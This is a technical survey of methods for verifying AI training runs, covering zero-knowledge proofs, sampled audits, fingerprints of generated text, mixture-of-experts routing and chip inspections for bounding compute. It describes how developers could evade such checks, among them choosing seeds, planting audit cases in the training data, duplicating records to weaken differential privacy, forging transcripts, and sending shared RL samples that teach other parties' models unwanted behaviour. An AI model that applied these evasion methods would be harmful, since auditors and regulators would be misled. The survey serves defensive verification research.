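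Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w·x for an input x. If the right answer is y and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. The prover stores each number to two decimal places as a whole number, so 0.53 becomes 53. The product of two such numbers has four decimal places, and the prover cuts it back to two by splitting off a remainder r. With w = 0.53, x = 1.50, y = 0.40 and a learning rate η of 0.10, the step looks like this:

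| Quantity | Equation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction a | w·x = 100a + r₁ | 53 × 150 = 100 × 79 + 50 |
| Error e | e = a − y | 39 = 79 − 40 |
| Gradient g | e·x = 100g + r₂ | 39 × 150 = 100 × 58 + 50 |
| Change u | η·g = 100u + r₃ | 10 × 58 = 100 × 5 + 80 |
| New weight w′ | w′ = w − u | 48 = 53 − 5 |

The prover must also prove that each remainder is between 0 and 99. Otherwise, it could choose almost any value for a and make up the difference with r₁. These range checks are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so they add a lot of work. For functions such as exponentials, many systems have the prover show that its values appear in a public table.

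The prover encodes all the values as polynomials so that the equations hold exactly when two polynomials are identical. The verifier then compares those two polynomials at one random point instead of checking each equation. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier picks the point from a field of about 2¹²⁸ numbers, a false claim has a chance of at most about 3 × 10⁻³³ of passing.

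Ordinary arithmetic would have given a new weight of about 0.471 instead of 0.48. Real systems keep many more digits, but they usually still prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU performs. Rounding also lets different data produce the same result. If x had been 1.49, the new weight would still be 0.48. So even with a perfect proof, the developer must commit to its data before training.

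### Joining the steps

To prove a whole run, the prover has to show that each step starts with the weights the previous step ended with. It can do this in one large proof, but with most compact proof systems it would need to hold every intermediate value in memory at once. Alternatively, it can use recursion, proving after each step both that the step was correct and that it has checked a valid proof for all the earlier ones. The last proof then covers the whole run and needn't be any larger than the first.

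The early systems were for small models. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about a second. Generating the proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, which the prover can reuse for other models. *zkDL* (2023) combined proofs across layers and training steps, and proving took less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which uses recursion. Its final proof is 1.36 MB, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

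Producing that proof is much slower. Kaizen took 22 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights, on batches of 16 images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the figure as about 15 minutes in *zkLLMPoT*. Even at that speed, proving 78,000 steps, the length of Jia and colleagues' ResNet-20 run, would take more than two years.

Liang and colleagues still consider it impractical to prove every gradient computation for a large language model. Their system instead proves how well a finished model scores on text an auditor chooses. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This is fast enough to be useful, but the proof doesn't show where the weights came from.

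### Proving that a model is close to the best one

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) raised another objection to proving the whole training path. A prover who chooses the random seed can train many models honestly, pick a favorite, and prove only that run. The researchers trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of five data sets, changing only the seed. Depending on the data set, between 1.5% and 13.5% of the confident predictions changed under at least one seed. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was above 55% or below 45%, which is a low bar. A lender could choose a seed to turn down a particular applicant, and the resulting model would still come with a valid proof.

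Deriving the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, only partly prevents this, because their formula still leaves the developer billions of seeds to choose from. For a large model, the main obstacle to trying many seeds would be the computation needed to retrain it for each one.

Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. Their method is for convex loss functions, which have a single lowest point. Developers often add a term (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. This makes the loss curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so the gradient, which is zero at the lowest point w*, grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from it. Therefore

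‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ

If λ is 0.1 and the gradient has a length of 0.001, the model is within 0.01 of the best one. The prover has to prove only this one gradient, however many steps training took. For logistic regression, the researchers proved distances below 0.01 on all five data sets, in 0.2 to 4.9 hours. They then sampled 1,000 models within 0.01 of the best one for each data set, and none of the confident predictions changed.

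The method doesn't work for neural networks in general, because their loss functions aren't convex. It also doesn't serve the original purpose of proof-of-learning, since it doesn't show who did the training or how much computation they used.

### Proving samples of a very large run

The 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive and would reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that neither problem is fundamental. Their four-part design is for the main training phase of dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

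The developer first commits to its data, its starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, the number formats, the order of additions and the values to be hashed. The auditor sees only its hash. To connect the specification to real machines, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves one complete step on them from the starting weights.

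At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer, including the layer's input and output. Each step's hashes are chained to those of the step before, so the developer can't revise them later.

The developer computes these hashes itself, so it could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never ran. The auditor therefore installs network taps, devices that hash the traffic between machines, and the resulting hashes have to match the developer's. The taps can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine. A weaker version uses signed software on programmable network cards, which some clusters already have.

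A cryptographic proof can cover a sample of the training operations. The auditor commits to a secret seed before training and reveals it once the developer's hashes are final. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The developer reruns the selected operations on its GPUs and feeds the results to a public checking program, which compares them with the hashes and verifies the arithmetic. A zero-knowledge virtual machine then proves that the checking program ran correctly, without revealing any of the values.

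Unlike earlier systems, this one would check the GPU's own arithmetic. The program splits each 16-bit number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as whole numbers, and uses equations to enforce the GPU's rounding rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total requires about 90 equations. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B would need about 5 × 10¹³ equations, more than current proof systems can handle.

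In exact arithmetic, the verifier can check that C = A·B by picking a random vector r and comparing A·(B·r) with C·r, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. But the two sides add their terms in different orders, so with GPU rounding they can differ even when C is correct. The design therefore checks 4,605 random entries of C, which reduces the number of equations to about 7 × 10⁹. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

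A single wrong entry is much harder to find. The matrix in this example has about 33.6 million entries, so a check of 4,605 would find one wrong entry about once in 7,300 attempts, even if the auditor had picked the right step and the right operation. An exact replay is the stricter test for the steps it covers because it compares all the resulting weights, and the main advantage of the proof is secrecy.

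### Measurements and estimates

Only one of the main cost figures comes from a direct measurement.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that is still to be optimised |
| Total slowdown for Llama 3.1 405B | about 2–10% | Sum of the two figures above |
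| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
| All proofs for a run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Calculation for one mix of checks |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Forecast |

The 2–10% covers training in a way that can be checked later but excludes nearly all the proving, so it isn't comparable to the earlier factor of 500,000. A "complete step" here covers 2,048 tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one H100 at 50% utilisation could do that much training in about ten seconds, while the proof would take over 7,000 GPU-hours, or about 2.6 million times as long. Proving therefore takes at least as much compute as the earlier estimate suggested, and the design is practical because the developer proves only a tiny part of the run.

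Meta's batches of 16 million tokens were also about 7,800 times as large as the one in the calculation, so either proving a step would take much more work or the auditor would also have to sample within the batch.

In a run of 100,000 steps, the $326,000 would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and checks of ten complete steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten complete steps would have less than a 10% chance of including a false one. About 100 of the single-operation checks would fall on false steps, but each would expose the cheating only if it also picked a false operation. The security analysis uses a larger sample of 1,000 steps, which would miss all the false ones with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. At $14,000 per step, checking that many complete steps could cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues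 acknowledge that their design detects widespread cheating but would probably miss a single, carefully chosen false step.

They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a full language model in the GPU's own number formats. They aim to produce one for a model with only a million weights, and they say that failing could force them to redesign the protocol. The network taps also require a way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model, which remains unsolved because Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for them.

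Faulty hardware is another problem. Large clusters produce an undetected calculation error roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 of them. An exact check could reject an honest developer because of one error, but if the auditor tolerates such errors, a dishonest developer could disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults.

The 36-month forecast depends on coordinated progress on these problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the main alternative, custom verification chips, to take six to ten years. Their design may well be faster, but the forecast is hard to assess until someone proves the gradient computation for even a small model.

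### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if a developer could prove every training step, the commitment would fix the data without showing what it was. A developer could commit to a file labelled as an encyclopedia that contained stolen medical records, and zero knowledge would hide the contents from everyone else. The verifier could ask for further proofs about the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a set share of sampled documents, but this is only as reliable as the classifier. The training proof also covers only the declared run, so it wouldn't reveal other models the developer had trained elsewhere.

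A valid proof of a true statement may still not prove what the verifier needs to know. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. They changed only the training data, leaving the cryptography and the training algorithm intact.

In the paper's main example, an auditor wants to know whether an insurer's model judges claims accurately, while the insurer wants to deny as many as possible. If the insurer knows the audit cases in advance, it can put them in the training data with the right answers and surround each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny", two for every numerical feature. A decision tree trained on this data learns to answer the audit cases correctly and deny nearly everything else. The insurer can then truthfully prove both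 that it trained the model correctly on the committed data and that the model passes the audit. In experiments, a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source.

Statistical comparisons of the training and audit data don't reliably expose the attack. The insurer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike, and Luck and colleagues prove that this always defeats Welch's t-test, a standard test.

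Another of their attacks directly targets a proof of training, and the attacker doesn't need to know any audit data. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much a model can reveal about any one record, and the amount of noise depends on how much a single record could influence the result. If the developer puts several copies of someone's record in the data, that person has more influence than the calculation allows for. The noise then no longer gives them the promised protection, but the proof that the developer ran the private training algorithm correctly is still valid.

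Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Whether three of those six are vulnerable depends on how they are used, because their papers suggest auditing with public data sets but don't fully specify the audit. The researchers stress that they haven't broken the underlying proofs. They propose testing the model on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data, and they prove that a protocol built this way certifies how the model will behave on new cases.

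The order of events matters here for the same reason as in replay, where the prover has to commit before the verifier draws the segments. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer likewise commits to the model before the auditor reveals the test text. But the auditor can't safely reuse that text, because the developer has seen it and could train the next model on it. Fresh test data also doesn't seem to stop the attack on differential privacy, which depends entirely on the training data. To stop that attack, the verifier would also need proof that nobody's record appears more than once, and a developer could try to get around this with slightly altered copies.

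## Which parts of present-day model training can a transcript cover?

Most of the protocols described so far assume one network, a data set that exists before training starts, and a single sequence of gradient steps. Developers still do the first phase of language-model training roughly this way, though on a much larger scale than the *Training Witnesses* test, which used 2 billion weights. In later phases, the model often generates its own training data. For now, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models and training across several data centres from their design. All three need records that a plain transcript lacks.

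### Why replay doesn't verify reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers a prompt, a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The gradient step makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

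Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the developer falsely records one of the wrong answers as correct, its advantage becomes 1.48, and training reinforces a mistake. A verifier who replays the gradient step will still get the recorded weights, because the false reward is one of the recorded inputs. The replay would also succeed if the developer had written the answer by hand or copied it from another model.

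*OVIG* requires the developer to commit to a fixed data set before training, but the developer can't do this for samples the model generates during training, because they depend on weights that don't exist yet. The transcript would instead have to record, for each sample, the prompt, the model version that generated it, the sampling settings and seed, the tokens, any tool output, and the reward.

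False samples can hide skipped work, and they can also harm other parties' models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) found that when several parties share samples in an RL run, a dishonest party's samples could earn the full reward and still teach the other parties' models unwanted behaviour. This is possible because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer.

### Fingerprinting generated text

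The best-known check on generated samples is TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed for customers who pay someone else to run a model. Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1). Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest, which rounding affects least, and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through the same model, computes its own 128 values and compares them with the encoded ones.

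Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits. The verifier rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Secretly altered prompts produced at least 67, and a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false acceptances or rejections in these tests.

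Checking a finished text is faster than generating it because the model can process all its tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. Creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues put the equivalent step in zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, at 986 seconds.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used it in a real training run. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of RL experiments on a model with 32 billion weights, in which volunteers' computers generated the samples and the company's own machines performed the gradient steps. Fingerprinting slowed generation by about 1%. Checks typically took less than a minute, partly because the validators examined only a random part of what each volunteer submitted. The validators expelled volunteers whose files failed the checks.

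This arrangement is almost the reverse of proof-of-learning, because it verifies the samples but requires trusting whoever performs the updates. A regulator who doesn't trust the developer would have to check both the samples and the updates.

### Did the model really choose these tokens?

A matching fingerprint shows that the model was run on the text, but not that the model wrote it. A cheat can write any text, run it through the right model and submit genuine fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheaper model drafts the text and the expensive one only reads it.

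INTELLECT-2 therefore had extra checks. A formula chose each volunteer's prompts so that nobody could pick easy ones. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1. The validators also looked for clusters of tokens to which the model gave low probability, which would suggest that a smaller model had written them. The last two checks test whether the text is plausible, so they don't exclude text written to look plausible. Blagoev and colleagues tried a similar probability check against their own attacks, and it stopped only some of them.

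Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a stricter test based on a shared random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and picking the highest total:

token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the score, or logit, of candidate i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is noise generated from the seed. Suppose T is 1, two candidate tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.2, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.4. Their totals are 5.3 and 5.6, so the system must pick the second. If rounding changes the verifier's logits to 5.01 and 4.19, its totals are 5.31 and 5.59, and it still picks the second. If a provider submitted the first token, that token's total would be 0.28 below the winning total. The verifier adds up such gaps over many tokens.

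With a shared seed, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The test could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The test needs no fingerprints, so it adds no work for the provider, but the verifier still has to run the model over the text. Karvonen and colleagues say that running it over existing text is often three to five times as fast as generation in practice, while Jaghouar and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times as fast.

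These tests used ordinary chat prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens, not RL training. In an RL transcript, the seed would also have to come from something the developer can't choose, such as a public random value. Otherwise the developer could try many seeds and keep the answers it liked.

Exact regeneration would remove the need for a tolerance. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, now support calculations whose results don't depend on the other requests in the batch. A verifier using the same hardware and software could then demand identical tokens. Blagoev and colleagues also recommend reproducible operations and shared seeds, but didn't implement them. Until exact regeneration is in use, tolerances remain a weakness. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that checks that allow a tolerance,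 including TOPLOC, often missed harmful deviations within the accepted range or blamed the wrong machine.

### Tools and rewards

Even if the model did write an answer, the reported reward may be false. INTELLECT-2's volunteers themselves ran the tests on the code the model wrote, and the validators checked only that the reported rewards were within the allowed range. A volunteer who reported 1 for a wrong answer would have passed that check.

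A verifier can recompute a reward if it comes from comparing a number or running a test program. The transcript then needs to include the exact test code and a copy of the software environment, and the environment has to work. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a check of 14,601 environments for training a coding model. The check found 6.9% of them invalid, mostly because they failed their own tests of the starting state. Other failures were intermittent, so the developers retried them. A verifier who gets a different reward on such a task can't easily tell cheating from a broken environment.

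Other rewards are harder to recompute. If another model scores the outputs, the verifier needs that model's weights and a way to check its scores. Human ratings can't be replayed. A web search may return different pages a week later, so the developer would have to save the results. The verifier would then need some evidence that the saved results were genuine, such as the search company's signature.

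*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a small RL experiment that links every action in the environment and every update in a hash chain. The log is detailed enough to replay the recorded actions exactly, but the researchers stress that an exact replay doesn't show that the claimed training procedure produced the record or that the logging software recorded events accurately.

### How much does a gradient-only transcript leave out?

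Each round of INTELLECT-2 trained the model on 4,096 samples, 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, in eight gradient steps. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as many operations as training, so gradient steps made up 1/5.5 of the total, or about 18%. Elsewhere they give a rounder ratio of four to one, which would make the share 20%.

If the samples averaged 6,000 tokens, a round used about 24.6 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training on them would take 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (24.6 × 10⁶), or 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so generating these samples would take a third as much computation as training on them, which is far below the reported ratio.

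| Part of the round | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight gradient steps | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18% |
| Generating the samples used for training | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6% |
| Other generation | 19.7 × 10¹⁸ | 76% |

Much of the computation in the last row probably went into samples that never reached the trainer. If all 16 answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from them. The system therefore discarded such groups and generated more. The exact split depends on how Jaghouar and colleagues counted operations. The average length affects the totals but not the shares.

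Even a perfect replay of all eight gradient steps would let a verifier check less than a fifth of the computation. Fingerprinting the samples used for training would raise the share to about a quarter. To cover the rest, the developer would also have to commit to the discarded samples and their rewards, so that the verifier could check that they met the rule for discarding. Otherwise, the developer could attribute any amount of computing to discarded samples, which matters for a limit on total compute.

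TOPLOC fingerprints are small enough that storage is not the obstacle. Fingerprints for 24.6 million tokens take up about 0.2 GB. If the whole last row were discarded samples, the round would have produced 13.5 times as many tokens, and their fingerprints would take up 2.7 GB, compared with 62 GB for one copy of the model's weights.

### Asynchronous updates

Waiting for every answer to finish before updating the model would leave many chips idle, so developers let generation and training overlap. In INTELLECT-2, the answers came from a version of the model at least two rounds old. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system that pauses unfinished answers, updates the model, and resumes the answers with the new weights, so one answer can contain passages from several versions. For such a system, the transcript has to record which version generated each token.

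The developer also has to keep those versions. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the last five, which is enough for checks during training but not for an audit a year later. Storing every version takes less space if the developer saves only the changes, because consecutive versions are very similar. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of the weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, don't change in a typical RL step, because the update is too small to affect the rounded value. The compressed changes took about 1/79 of the space of a full copy. At that rate, a 62 GB version would shrink to 0.8 GB, though versions several steps apart would differ more. These copies are enough to check generation, but replaying the updates also requires the higher-precision weights and the optimizer state.

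Successive versions of a model are also hard to tell apart because they are similar. Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC has much more difficulty detecting slight changes from further training than detecting a different model. A fingerprint may therefore fail to show whether a sample came from the recorded version or the one before it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so the token goes through different weights.

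Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and ran the same text through the program used for training. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

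They then recorded the routes during generation and made the training program follow them. This halved a standard measure of the difference between the two programs' probabilities, bringing it close to a dense model's level, and slowed training by 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) reports a 38% reduction on another measure with almost no slowdown. But *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of software for large RL runs, warns that recording routes may help little when updates are asynchronous, because the programs then also differ for other reasons.

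Miles stores a 32-bit number for each chosen expert, so the record for a model with 48 routed layers and eight experts per token in each layer would take 1,536 bytes per token, compared with 8 bytes for a TOPLOC fingerprint.

Matching routes don't remove all the extra noise. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the logits of a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model.

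| Token position | Standard deviation of the difference | Differences above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.0001% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 0.240 | 0.47% |
| Mixture of experts, at least one different expert | 0.343 | 1.62% |

This may be because routing earlier tokens differently affects later tokens. At this noise level, the gap of 0.28 in the seed example would be unremarkable. Karvonen and colleagues also had more trouble with a mixture-of-experts model. Their basic score could reliably detect a small change in temperature when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when they allowed for several types of GPU.

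Researchers recorded routes to make training more stable, and they didn't test the record against a dishonest developer. Like the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues, the route record would give the developer some influence over the replay, because a false route sends a token through experts the router would not have chosen. A verifier should accept a route that differs from its own only if the experts' scores were nearly tied. Some models also limit how many tokens an expert can take. A token's route can then depend on the rest of the batch, so the transcript needs to record the whole batch.

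### Many chips and many sites

When a developer splits a training step across chips in one data centre, the transcript still has to prove the same thing, but the verifier also has to know how the developer divided the work and in what order the chips combined their results. Donaghy and colleagues showed a way to do this for 48 GPUs, at about a fifth of normal speed.

When machines with different owners train a model together, one of them may send false results. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers pipelines in which each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. It compares each machine's results with running averages of earlier ones and flags outliers. *SENTINEL* rejects random spot checks because some attacks can damage a model within a few steps. This is a good reason when protecting a run in progress, but it matters less to a regulator, who can check afterwards and reject the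 model. Running averages would also be little use against a developer who controls all the machines and can make false results look normal from the start.

Sites with slow connections can train separate copies of a model and merge them periodically, a method called DiLoCo. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, each copy takes four or eight steps between merges, and a compressed version of the method sends only about 4–5% of the values in each update. In principle, this suits replay quite well, because a verifier could pick one site and one interval, replay those few steps from the last merged model, and check that the recorded updates from all the sites add up to the next merged model. The transcript would need each site's data order and optimizer state, the state of the merging step, and any part of an update that a site held back for later. The experiments measured communication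 and model quality, so they don't show how well such an audit would work.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train models on text that another model wrote. If the text is finished before training starts, a verifier can check its hashes and replay the gradient steps as with any other data set. But the transcript doesn't show which model wrote the text or how much computation generating it took.

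In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. The student may train on the teacher's text or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Either way, replaying the student's training shows only that it learned from the recorded outputs. The developer could have changed those outputs or used a different teacher than the one claimed.

A fuller transcript would include the prompts, the sampling seeds, the discarded outputs and a hash of the teacher's weights. A verifier with access to the teacher could then test a sample of the text with TOPLOC or a shared seed. It could check recorded probabilities by rerunning the teacher and comparing the values directly. Existing tests of TOPLOC and DiFR suggest this would work for text, although the researchers mainly tested short answers they had generated themselves from chat prompts, not large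 data sets made for training.

If the teacher belongs to another company, the verifier would need that company's help, which a competitor may have little reason to give. And if the teacher learned from forbidden data, some of what it learned could pass to the student even if every document in the student's record is allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a possible requirement that any model used for large-scale inference have a declared training history. The requirement is meant to rule out false records when a verifier reruns only part of the work, but it could also help here by giving the verifier a record of the teacher's training to check. The verifier would then also need the transcripts of any models that produced training data for the teacher.

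## Can verified transcripts bound a developer's total training compute?

A sound transcript shows that the developer did at least the recorded training, which sets a minimum on its total compute. Checking a compute limit requires a maximum, which replay can't establish because it covers only recorded training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that schemes that prove a machine did useful work have the same limitation, because these schemes give only lower bounds on the declared work.

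An upper limit on training compute has to come from the hardware. If a developer's chips could perform at most K operations in a year, it can't have used more than K for training. For a company with few chips, that limit may be low enough to show compliance. But large developers also use their chips to serve customers, so K can be far above the training compute they report. If the chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year and the law allows 4 × 10^25 for training, the company has to show that capacity for at least 6 × 10^25 operations was used for something else or left idle.

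If the verifier can account for an amount V of the capacity, then

hidden compute ≤ K − V

Proving a minimum amount of compute for the permitted work therefore sets a maximum for all other work. If V is overstated, the excess leaves room for an equal amount of hidden training, and if K omits any chip, the bound is wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into four checks: that the declared uses of chips took place, that those uses follow the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no unknown data centres. Replay addresses only the first. A cheat will probably exploit whichever check is weakest, so even a very good replay protocol adds little if nobody has counted the chips.

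### Tracing the weights on each chip

Shavit's 2023 scheme would account for chips' activity by taking snapshots of the weights in their memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into shards and put one shard on each chip. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software interrupts the work, copies the shard to the owner's storage and hashes it. The hash stays in memory that only this software can write to, or goes to a server the verifier trusts. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot.

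The owner then has to explain each hash by naming a transcript of a training run that produced weights containing the logged shard. It has to keep transcripts of every run, including small ones, because the size of a run can't be determined from a shard.

To check a transcript without exposing the data, the two sides use a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both have secured and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the owner's files against hashes submitted earlier, replays selected segments, compares the result with the logged shard, and outputs only pass or fail.

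An owner might disable the logging, so inspectors also visit randomly chosen chips or have them shipped to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of physical tampering. To choose chips at random, inspectors need a complete list of them, so Shavit proposes that governments track each chip from the factory to its owner and keep a shared directory.

Shavit defines the proof-of-training-transcript problem. A protocol must accept an honest transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁. A spoof is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings. The protocol is J-efficient if verification takes at most J time. It is F-hard if no method taking less than F time can turn the true transcript into a spoof that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂. The goal is a small J and a very large F.

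As in data forging, the forger has the true transcript to work from. The verifier also sees only one shard, so a false transcript has to match only part of the model. Shavit argues informally that this doesn't make forgery much easier, because the surrounding weights would need a believable history too. He leaves a provably secure protocol to future work. But the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, so the developer commits to a transcript without knowing them.

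### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

A snapshot is incriminating only if the run had already passed the legal threshold when the chip took it. Let H be the number of operations that the run performs after that point. If the owner has C chips, each capable of a operations a day, and the run lasts T days, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of Tₘ days is

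s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

where p is the desired chance of detection and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction H/(aTC) is the share of the owner's chips in the run, and 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot in the period. With f = 0.1 and a period of 30 days, that chance is 95%.

A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the last 2.8 × 10^25 operations are incriminating. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second without pause. At that speed, the incriminating operations would take at least 888 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each inspection has a 0.84% chance of finding evidence, and about 272 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding some. Chips in a real run would never reach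 the theoretical speed, so the run would need more of them and be easier to detect.

Shavit's own figures, for the same settings, show how strongly the workload depends on the size of the run.

| Operations to detect (H) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
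| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These guarantees apply to a run of at least twice the threshold, with H operations before the threshold and H after it. To catch a run soon after it passes the threshold, the verifier has to choose a smaller H and inspect more chips. Spreading the run over a longer time on fewer chips hardly helps the owner, because more inspections take place during the run. Shavit found that even a run 100 times longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time increases the chance of detection.

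For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The assumed number of chips now looks too low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

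The 90% is also only the chance of finding a relevant chip. The verifier then has to reject the false transcript that the owner offers to explain the shard found there. If one forged transcript can explain every shard from a secret run and pass replay, inspecting more chips won't help.

### When forging takes less compute than training

Suppose the verifier doesn't have snapshots but knows how many chips a developer owns and that they were in use all spring. The developer declares a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would account for all of that time. If the developer can forge the transcript with 10% of the computation needed for training, the forgery takes 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That leaves 3.4 × 10^25 for a secret run, more than three times the EU threshold, and the declared run still matches the chip use the verifier knows about.

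Forging a training run of D operations with a fraction c of the computation frees (1 − c) × D operations for other uses. The forgery based on a tiny learning rate took at most about one three-hundredth of the honest computation, so it would free nearly all of D. A forgery that takes as much computation as the training it imitates (c = 1) may deceive the verifier about the data, but it frees no computation for another run on the same chips. The original definition, which required a spoof to take less computation than honest training, is therefore useful for bounding total compute as well as for settling ownership disputes.

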